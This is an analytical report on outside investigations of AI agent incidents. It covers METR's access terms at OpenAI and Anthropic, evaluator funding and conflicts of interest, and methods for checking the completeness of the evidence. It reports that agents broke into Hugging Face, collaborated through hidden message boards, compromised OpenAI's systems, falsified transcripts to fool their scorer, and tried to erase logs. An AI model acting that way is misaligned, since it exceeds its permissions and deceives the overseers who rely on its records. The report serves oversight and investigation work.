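The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it if both agree. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so it can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, which matters because staff who are unsure what they may disclose tend to say less, even if they want to help.

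Eight weeks is about 40 working days, compared with six at OpenAI, and the cases are much smaller. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each involving a single agent. METR should be able to read those transcripts closely, which was impossible with the more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI, and still have time to look for related behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic still has some control, because any extension needs its consent and its promise to give METR enough time is a statement of intent. In October it also gave six METR employees broader, longer-term access and let them publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

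METR does not appear to have published a report on the four incidents by early November. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4. METR published a study of Anthropic's research speed the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. Until the incident report appears, readers can compare the two companies' terms but not what investigators achieved under them.

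### The dispute over OpenAI's limits

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the investigators, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He is right to regard the omission of the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems as serious, because an agent that can take over the systems of the company that runs it may be able to interfere with its own monitoring.

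Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, rejected the idea that trade secrets make broader access impossible. She said nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders can examine their systems. The comparison is weaker because investigators in those industries often have legal powers that METR lacked. But Anthropic's agreement supports her point without depending on such powers. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has similar secrets, yet it let its staff share confidential information with investigators.

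An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said that OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. Wijk and colleagues also defended the arrangement, saying that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had provided more data at their request, and had let them in while its own investigation was still under way. These are good answers to the complaint that OpenAI gave outsiders only token access, but they don't explain why the agreement excluded OpenAI's own conduct.

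Some critics argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the scope, could redact the report and could decline to invite METR back. METR admits that it considered this last risk while drafting the report.

OpenAI clearly controlled what the investigators could study, but there is less evidence that it controlled what they concluded. They told OpenAI twice that its data was inadequate, and OpenAI eventually provided more. They also published findings that were embarrassing for the company, including how readily its agents had joined the attack. Their answers to the seven questions can reasonably be called independent, but it would be misleading to call their work an independent investigation of the whole incident. Their own title describes the investigation as brief and limits it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

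Another objection is that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that the agents had begun using message boards before the period the investigators could study. They had the transcript of the agent that started the main board on July 8, so they could explain how that board began, but not why OpenAI's models had developed the habit. Withdrawing might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering more access, since the company had already announced an outside assessment. But it might also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and without the investigators' evidence about how agents coordinated and falsified records.

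Publishing was probably the better choice because the investigators could state the limits openly. The danger is that other companies will invite outside investigators under the same scope, letting them study what the agents did but not the decisions of the company's own staff.

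## Who pays, and what unpaid work does for independence

OpenAI decided what the investigators could study but did not pay them, in line with METR's standard policy. The roughly $400,000 of free model use that Wijk and colleagues reported came as API credits, which cover the cost of running a company's models. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined the team under a contract with METR, which has since listed him among its technical staff.

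"Unpaid" here means only that the company under investigation paid no fee. The investigators were not volunteers, and METR funds its work mostly through donations.

### METR's payment policy and its donors

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

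Most of the money now comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and the UK AI Security Institute also contributes. A group of philanthropists backed a joint project between METR and the research organization RAND, and about $17 million of that went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised far more than that, $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

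Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get $142 million a year. This is misleading because the $71 million consists of new commitments, which may cover several years, and donors might not repeat them.

METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise a regulator, the European AI Office, on the risk of losing control of AI systems. It does not sell its expertise to the companies it assesses.

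### How an unpaid investigator can still depend on a company

METR's policy removes fees as a way for a company to influence an investigator, but a company can also gain influence through free computing, the prospect of future invitations, and personal or career ties.

Unlike a consultant who lives on fees, METR doesn't have to think about the next contract while writing up its findings. But refusing a fee doesn't give an investigator control of the text. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version. METR also took no fee for its study of research speed at Anthropic, and the company redacted that study heavily.

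The same study is also some of the best evidence that METR will publish findings a company dislikes. According to KSL, a Utah news site, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up. METR published this in the month that Anthropic planned to go public. An evaluator hoping for another fee from Anthropic would have had a reason to soften the finding.

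Free computing is harder to judge. The $400,000 in credits was about 0.6 percent of what METR raised in six months, so METR could probably have paid for them itself. But paying would not have made the investigators much less dependent on OpenAI, because only OpenAI could raise their usage limit and switch off the model's cyber safeguards.

Credits spent on one investigation also don't leave METR with more money. The free access that METR receives for its other work is more like a subsidy. Barnes wrote that several labs provide it for research even when METR isn't evaluating their models, and she listed it among METR's conflicting incentives. A company offended by a report could withdraw that access and slow unrelated projects. The yearly value of the free tokens, which METR calls "significant", would be a better measure of its dependence than the cost of the OpenAI investigation.

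#### The next invitation

METR needs companies to give it access again, and its investigators have admitted that this influenced judgment calls in the OpenAI report, though they stand by its conclusions. They also worried that a harsh report might lead every developer to refuse outsiders access after a serious incident.

The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, which few consultants would do, but readers can't tell which passages it affected. If the investigators are right that it didn't change their conclusions, it probably affected their tone, their emphasis and what they chose not to press.

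Donations can't fix this problem, because METR would still need OpenAI's permission to read OpenAI's transcripts even if its budget doubled. Even an investigator with a guaranteed income and no plans to work with OpenAI again would worry about deterring other companies, because companies are free to refuse access.

#### Friends, former employers and donors

Infobae notes that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that many of these people could not legally audit the companies if they were accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client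 would generally have a conflict of interest.

Investigators with no such ties would be hard to find. Someone who has never worked near a frontier lab may not know which training records to ask for, and METR hires from the same small group of researchers as the companies do. The career risk therefore extends to future jobs, because investigators may be writing about their next employer. METR could manage much of this without banning former lab staff, by keeping people off cases that involve close friends or recent employers and publishing each named investigator's remaining ties. It has already committed to disclosing in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove.

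Critics have also looked at where METR's donors got their money. Protos relayed, without verifying it, a claim by Substack author Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares held by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund foundations that support METR. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, one of the organizations Bass named, replied that the shares had not literally gone to it. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other foundation in his claim.

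The allegation is weak as it stands, but it points to a gap in METR's donation policy. The rule in *Why donate?* bars gifts from AI company employees but doesn't mention shareholders, and a donor with a large stake in Anthropic has as much reason as an employee to want a favorable report. METR could answer this criticism by stating which of its major donors hold such stakes.

### Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays

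On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund the work directly because it is urgent, but believes that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

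Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* describes this as money to expand evaluation capacity, so the figure shouldn't be read as what Accenture will earn from assessing Claude.

Accenture and Anthropic were already in business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture makes money by helping large organizations adopt Claude. Even an unpaid evaluation by Faculty would harm another part of its own company if it found Claude unsafe to deploy.

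Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The arrangement with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. Having several AI companies as clients would make Accenture less worried about losing any one of them, but it would also give Accenture a stake in the whole industry's reputation.

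Paying evaluators has practical advantages. Accenture can assign more people than a small nonprofit, and a contract can require it to start on a given date. But a contract can restrict what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to working with it. If Anthropic applies this to Faculty, then Faculty, which has the larger commercial interest, will also have less freedom to publish than METR.

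### The open letter on commercial conflicts

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. AFP quotes three minimum conditions from the letter:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator.
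- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions allow a company to pay an evaluator a fixed fee regardless of its findings. Accenture's problem is the ban on other commercial business, which a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff seems plainly to break. The terms aren't public, so it is unclear whether any of Accenture's pay depends on results.

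Going by its published terms, METR meets all three conditions. But none of the conditions addresses the need to be invited back, a pressure METR itself has admitted to. An evaluator could meet all three and still soften a report to protect its access. A rule against ending an evaluator's access because of its findings would address this more directly.

Neither AFP nor Tom's Guide reports a direct reply from Anthropic or Accenture. Anthropic prefers pooled or government money in the long run, which would address the fee but not the business group. OpenAI's position is softer than the letter's. According to Reuters, it said in September that companies and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, which is easier than avoiding them.

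### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is no experimental evidence yet on how payment affects AI investigators. The best evidence from another field is a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Each plant chose its auditor and paid for the audit. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants, and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system with four changes:

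1. The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. A separate technical team measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again, to check the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst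 polluters.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't have come from hiring more honest people. This is the finding that matters most for AI, because defenders of an evaluator often point to the integrity of its staff, and honest people may still write different reports under different incentives.

The trial does not support the idea that investigators should work for free. The auditors who told the truth were paid properly, but the plants no longer chose them or controlled their fees, and somebody checked their work. At OpenAI, the investigators took no fee, but the company still agreed to who came and decided what they could see. METR's policy matches only part of one of the trial's four changes.

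Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A company that set up a pooled fund but still chose its own investigators could not cite the Gujarat trial as evidence that its arrangement would work.

Several other differences limit the comparison, so the rate of false reports in Gujarat cannot be used to estimate how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, whereas much of an incident report is judgment about motives and causes. The law required the audits in Gujarat, while an AI company can usually refuse an investigation. The Gujarat auditors competed for routine work in a market with many firms, but METR is one of very few organizations able to investigate AI incidents and has a reputation to lose.

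As a workable equivalent of the repeat measurements, a second team could analyse a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the funder could publish any disagreement. This would be especially useful where investigators rely on AI agents to read most of the evidence, as they did at OpenAI.

### What unpaid work costs

METR lists about 25 technical staff. The six employees with long-term access at Anthropic would equal about a quarter of them, and OpenAI has now also signed an agreement with METR. If a few serious incidents happened in the same month, METR would have to neglect some of them. Gyges considers METR to have too few staff to be a meaningful check on even Anthropic alone. The $71 million should help, but Barnes has described recruitment as the main limit on METR's growth, partly because AI companies pay so much.

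Relying on donors also creates distortions, because donors choose causes that interest them. Most of METR's supporters care about catastrophic risks, so an agent's exposure of a few hundred people's medical records might attract less charitable money than a striking escape from a sandbox, even if it did more harm. Donors can also lose interest. METR's funding rose from requests for about $5 million per line of work to $71 million in half a year, and it could fall just as fast.

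A nonprofit also has no duty to investigate. METR offered to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the public was lucky that it had the staff and money to do so. If METR had been busy, nobody else would have been obliged to investigate. Small companies are at a particular disadvantage because the best-known investigators have good reasons to save their time for frontier labs and are unlikely to take on an incident at a little-known developer.

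Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that most of them are nonprofits still establishing themselves. He is right that they need reliable income, but a business that sells to the companies it investigates would bring back the conflict of interest that METR's policy removes.

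### Four ways to fund investigations

| Source of money | Who would normally choose the investigators | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company | The company | Quick, and a contract can require a response | Investigators want repeat business |
| A pooled industry fund | Whoever runs the fund | No single company controls an investigator's income | Companies could jointly limit the budget or steer the choice |
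| A government budget | A public agency | The law can impose a duty to investigate | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Philanthropy | The investigators, if the company agrees | No payment from the company | Unstable, and nobody has to respond |

Direct fees are the easiest form of payment to arrange, but they are the hardest to defend after a serious incident. An incident investigation may conclude that the client's managers were at fault, so the person who signs the contract could be one of the people under investigation. Direct fees are more acceptable for routine testing with a fixed method, where another evaluator can repeat the work.

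A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill to have outside experts check whether AI companies' safety measures work, would create a market for independent verification. Such a market would bring in more engineers and auditors, and eventually insurers. But plants in Gujarat used such a market to buy clean reports. Whether a market for AI verification did better would depend on the rules for who selects and pays the verifiers.

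Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but the Forum's members are the companies the investigators would examine. These companies should have no say in who investigates an incident, and should fix their contributions years in advance so that a harsh report can't lead to a smaller budget.

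Cost is not a serious obstacle. Anthropic plans to invest $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. One percent of that annual amount, $2 million, would cover the computing for five investigations as large as the one at OpenAI, even at the full $400,000 each.

Government funding would make it possible to impose a duty to respond, but governments have interests too. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and an administration that takes this view may not fund independent checks. A public funder can also become the subject of an inquiry. The UK AI Security Institute, which donates to METR, caused an incident in July through its own tests. If METR investigated that incident, it would face a conflict of interest that its ban on company money does not prevent.

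Philanthropy is the best of the funding sources now in use because it has already paid for an investigation that published unwelcome findings. A pooled fund or a public budget would be better in the long run if a body without company members assigned the investigators, paid them a fixed fee and had a second team check a sample of their work. But the investigators would still need the company's permission to enter unless the law gave them that right.

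## Building the record and testing whether it is complete

Once investigators are inside a company, they have to work out how much of the incident the company's records cover. At OpenAI, the main records Wijk and colleagues had were transcripts of individual agents' runs and a copy of the agents' message board in Artifactory.

### How the data grew

The number of transcripts grew from about 80 to about 285 and then to about 1,300 over the three visits. The investigators began with a partial reconstruction of the board, containing about 150,000 entries, and received the full 1.2 million late on the last day of the first visit.

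About 87 percent of the board's 1.2 million entries are pieces of some 5,900 files. Agents could write only short entries, so they cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Only about 63,000 entries are ordinary messages, so the board was less busy than the total suggests. The investigators decoded roughly three-quarters of the files but ran or inspected far fewer, so much of what the agents shared remains unexamined.

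How OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as how many it supplied. It assembled the 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities that agents used. Such a search is more likely to find agents that broke in than agents that planned or did research. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the main board's address followed by the agents' "zz" prefix. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

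The simple rule is better because outsiders can see what it leaves out. For example, it would leave out an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board. Going by the rounded totals, it also left out about 100 of the original 285 transcripts, so it was sensible to keep both sets.

The investigators could not tell from 285 transcripts whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. Once they had 1,300, they could trace nearly any message to its author and confirm that it usually did. They could then follow a project from one agent to the next, and found that a single agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

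A larger dataset also makes a failure to find something more informative. Suppose three agents had tried to warn a human about the attack. If the data contain a random share *c* of the agents, the chance that all three are missing is (1 − *c*)³. That is 34 percent when *c* is 0.3, and one in a million when *c* is 0.99. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn anyone, and the final dataset makes this much stronger evidence that none did than the second dataset would have.

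Not every finding uses the final dataset. For example, the investigators concluded from classifiers run on only 10 to 30 transcripts that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. A sample that small can show that the behaviour happened repeatedly, but gives only a rough idea of how common it was.

On their third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, but the extra data can't fully explain the discovery. If the 285 transcripts had the same rate of alteration as the final set, about 20 of them were already altered. An earlier AI search for deception had not found the alterations. The investigators found examples while following up on that search, then ran a new search specifically for tampering.

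### Measuring what was missing

The investigators estimated how much of the transcript record was missing by picking random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. This works because the board is a separate record of the same activity, so it still contains an agent's messages when that agent's transcript is missing.

On the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced three of those to their authors. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, found about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of those. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent, to allow for messages its search had missed.

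Nobody added a transcript between the count of three and the count of six, so the whole difference came from the search. The share of messages traced equals the share the dataset contains multiplied by the chance that the search finds a message it contains, so a poor search makes the dataset look less complete than it is. If OpenAI traced 25 percent of the messages and the dataset held 30 percent, its search found about 83 percent of those in the dataset.

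The investigators repeated the test on the final dataset with another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six more they identified a likely author but not the action, and for one they found nobody. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because one message fits two categories.)

Three of the six messages were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after the sender's transcript ended, so those transcripts were probably missing their endings. Two more, both from the same agent, disappeared when the agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. That agent remarked in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

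The table adds 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with the exact binomial method. Each interval gives the range of true shares that fit the sample reasonably well.

| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval | Published wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' search of the 285 transcripts | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% | "a minority" |
| OpenAI's search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% | None |
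| OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% | "roughly 30%" |
| Final set, author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6–99.97% | "well over 95%" |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% | "a bit over 90%" |

The first sample, of fifteen messages, was too small to be conclusive. Its initial result only just supports "a minority", and once OpenAI had found six authors, the sample was no longer enough to rule out that the investigators had most of the activity. The larger sample resolved this uncertainty. Its published figure of 30 percent is at the top of the interval, so the figure depends on OpenAI's judgment about how many messages its search missed.

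"Well over 95%" is fair as a best estimate for the final set, but a sample of 100 messages is slightly too small to prove it. If the investigators had sampled 300 messages and traced all but three, the interval would have started at about 97 percent. "A bit over 90%" is the estimate of how much of the agents' activity the dataset contains, and the true figure could be as low as 86 percent.

These intervals allow only for chance in the sampling, and they apply to messages, not agents. The 63,000 messages came from about 1,200 agents, an average of roughly 50 each. If the missing 1 percent, about 630 messages, came from agents that posted only five times each, the dataset would lack 126 agents. Agents that only read the board could also be missing, and this would not affect the estimate.

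The test also does not cover communication elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorized communication through Artifactory. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on July 20 it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for message boards. With that many places to look, the 95 percent estimate needed its own sampling test, even though one board could still have held nearly all the messages and some of the others may date from after July 13.

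### Putting events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent had an idea first or how quickly the others adopted it.

The investigators estimated when each transcript entry happened from the moments when an agent saw the real time, for example because it had checked the date on its computer or a website's reply included the time. Many of these clues existed only because agents had reached the internet without permission. Between two known times, the investigators assumed that every entry took equally long. If entry 100 happened at 14:00 and entry 160 at 14:30, they would put entry 120 at 14:10, because it is a third of the way through.

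They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 90 percent of the estimates were within about a minute. About 280 cases, or 0.2 percent, were off by more than five minutes, the worst by about nine hours.

The test overstates the method's accuracy, as the investigators acknowledge. Known times tend to cluster, so a time hidden for the test usually had other known times close to it on both sides. An action in a long stretch with no known times, or near the start or end of a run, is much harder to place, and some of those estimates may be hours off.

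OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated in between were right to within a few minutes. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the investigators' own data, but ten estimates is a small sample. If one estimate in five were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about 11 percent of the time.

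Errors of this size are acceptable in an hour-by-hour graph of the attack, but they often undermine a claim that one agent acted a few minutes before another. The reconstruction placed one apparent case of tampering before the board existed. The investigators now think either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was badly wrong, or no tampering took place.

### Why nobody could read all of it

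Assume, conservatively, that the average transcript was 2 million tokens long:

- 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each make 2.6 billion tokens.
- At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.95 billion words.
- A person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

Three people would need almost 22 years to read the transcripts. If the average transcript were a tenth as long, they would still need more than two years, even without taking notes or going back to check anything.

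The board is much shorter. At ten seconds a message, one person could read its 63,000 ordinary messages in 175 hours, so a slightly larger team could have read them all in a couple of weeks. But the messages are full of abbreviations and references to other agents' work, and the investigators found them hard to understand without the surrounding transcripts.

AI models can read far faster than people. At the final usage limit of 400 million tokens a minute, one pass through 2.6 billion tokens takes at least six and a half minutes. Twelve passes take at least 78 minutes, compared with 13 hours at the original limit. But the investigators still had to read the answers, and the AI agents they used for analysis produced well over a thousand pages.

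### The twelve AI searches

The investigators called these searches classifier sweeps. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour. It listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in each, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding transcripts, and wrote a summary. People read the summaries and checked selected passages.

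| Behaviour | What the sweep found | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Includes preparation, such as looking for exposed credentials |
| Communicating away from the main board | Several other channels | Missed one that another sweep found |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no successes | Can't exclude a success |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target except OpenAI | The investigators read the analysis quickly |
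| Large joint projects | Little that the report used | Mostly unread |
| Team structures | Little that the report used | Mostly unread |
| Helping other agents | Many examples | Good evidence that it happened, not of how often |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious code | Could have missed rare, serious cases |
| Evading security checks | Many examples in the 285 transcripts | Mostly unread for the final set |
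| Tampering with transcripts | At least 96 altered transcripts | Missed at least one known case |
| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence | Depends on the model recognizing it |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents that considered it | Ten results, several of them wrong |

The sweep that produced the figure of 700 in the first row also counted activities that clearly helped the attack, such as searching the internet for leaked Hugging Face passwords or keys. People often quote 700 as the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the number that ran commands on its servers could be much smaller. The sweep has no published error rate, so 700 is best treated as an estimate.

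Small changes in a definition can greatly change a result. The investigators reported that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria that included other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50 percent.

### What the AI analysis got wrong

The investigators caught several serious mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, they checked its claims and found that many were unsupported.

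Simpler automated methods had problems too. A keyword search for alerts that agents had set to go off when the scorer ran returned 351 messages, most of which the investigators think are false matches. When they sorted messages by project, the AI classifier was so bad at telling transcript tampering from other attempts to trick the scorer that they merged the two categories, which was better than publishing a precise division they didn't believe.

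Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They are less confident in their account of this incident than in accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. The errors they found were also the easiest to find, since a missing block of data eventually shows up in a graph but a slightly generous summary of one agent's behaviour probably doesn't.

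The most useful remedy is to measure how often a search misses cases. Investigators can count how many known cases the search finds. They can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If the search flagged none of 1,000 transcripts and readers found no cases in a random sample of 60, investigators could say with about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the 1,000 contained one. But one person would need years to read 60 long transcripts in full at the speed assumed above, so readers would have to sample sections.

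### Using a model that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of this analysis, and copies of it were among the attackers. The investigators worried that the model might share the agents' perspective, or that it might deliberately mislead the people it was working for.

The investigators saw signs of the first. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that summarized this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Asking another analysis agent, running the same model, to review the summary did not correct the bias. The second agent suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

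They noticed no specific case of lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They also pointed out that reading transcripts full of cooperating agents could make a model more inclined to cooperate with them.

Readers raised the same worry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. One commenter on the post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the method "would fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together. Others asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an openly available model. The investigators do not say in their report whether OpenAI ruled this out. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to sort messages by project, but it comes from the same family as Sol and may miss the same things.

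A wholesale cover-up is unlikely, because this model's analysis produced some of the report's most damaging findings, including the number of attackers and the altered transcripts. Selective understatement is harder to rule out. Reassuring findings, such as the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, are the most vulnerable to it, because a biased model could produce the same result by leaving out examples.

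A second model from another developer would help to estimate how many cases the first one missed. Suppose the first model flags 96 transcripts, the second flags 80, and 64 are on both lists. (Only the 96 comes from the real investigation.) If the two make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is 96 × 80 ÷ 64, or 120, so about eight cases are on neither list. If both models tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the true total will be higher.

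### Records that the agents altered

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain records that agents deliberately falsified. The falsified passages may show a command that never ran or a result the computer never returned. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human readers, but the investigators were using the same transcripts.

All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none. They also argued that tampering that hides itself completely is a large jump from these tests, so they would have expected to see attempts in between. This is a good reason to think undetected tampering was rare up to July 13, but a weaker one for later activity, because agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems over the following week.

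An altered transcript is still useful. The agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and the sweep for manipulated reasoning found no cases, so the chain of thought often shows what an agent was really doing. For most purposes, investigators need to check the 96 transcripts more closely but don't need to exclude them. But where an important conclusion depends on a single command or result, they should confirm that command or result from a record the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

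Agents also tried to remove evidence afterwards. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) explains that agents edited some logs they could access, even though they realized the transcripts did not come from those logs. The attempts failed because OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism. If OpenAI had relied on logs stored alongside the agents, the investigators might have had no trustworthy record.

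The investigators estimate that container resets destroyed the records of 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after the agents encountered the board. Their calculation first gave 7.5 percent, which they consider too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the correction. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase parts of their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, although a successful attempt might have erased the evidence that it happened.

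Any agent could also post on the board under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers verify that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Only 429 of the 63,000 messages were signed, so the investigators had to use the transcripts to establish who wrote the rest.

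### Preserving the evidence and testing it

Much of this work would have been easier if OpenAI had saved more at the start, but a company that has just discovered an intruder also has to stop it. OpenAI says that it preserved the storage of the compromised copy of Artifactory when it took that copy offline on July 5. Yet it told the investigators that switching to a fresh copy the next day had erased the messages on the earlier board. Both statements could be true if the messages were outside the storage that OpenAI saved. They could also both be true if the messages disappeared only from the live system, in which case the earlier board might still exist in the saved storage.

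On July 20, files that OpenAI had saved from the agents' outside storage account helped the two companies connect their investigations. But OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, which is a normal way to remove an intruder, though it destroys any evidence that nobody has copied.

A company and its investigators can use this checklist:

- **Copy before cleaning.** Save the disks, message channels and outside accounts before wiping or rebuilding anything. Note who made each copy and when, and store it where the agents have no access.
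- **Keep the main log out of the agents' reach.** Record commands and results from outside the container, and continue recording through resets.
- **Store an exact time for every action.** This costs little during a run and saves days of reconstruction afterwards.
- **Keep what is needed to repeat the run.** METR's July proposal, as summarized by The Decoder, asked for complete transcripts or environments. The company should save the prompts, the scorer and the software versions along with the model.
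- **Select records by a rule that outsiders can repeat.** Publish the rule, say which agents it would miss, and keep the records that did not match.
- **Test completeness against a separate record.** Sample at least 300 items if the aim is to show that well over 95 percent are present. Publish the number sampled, the number traced and the interval.
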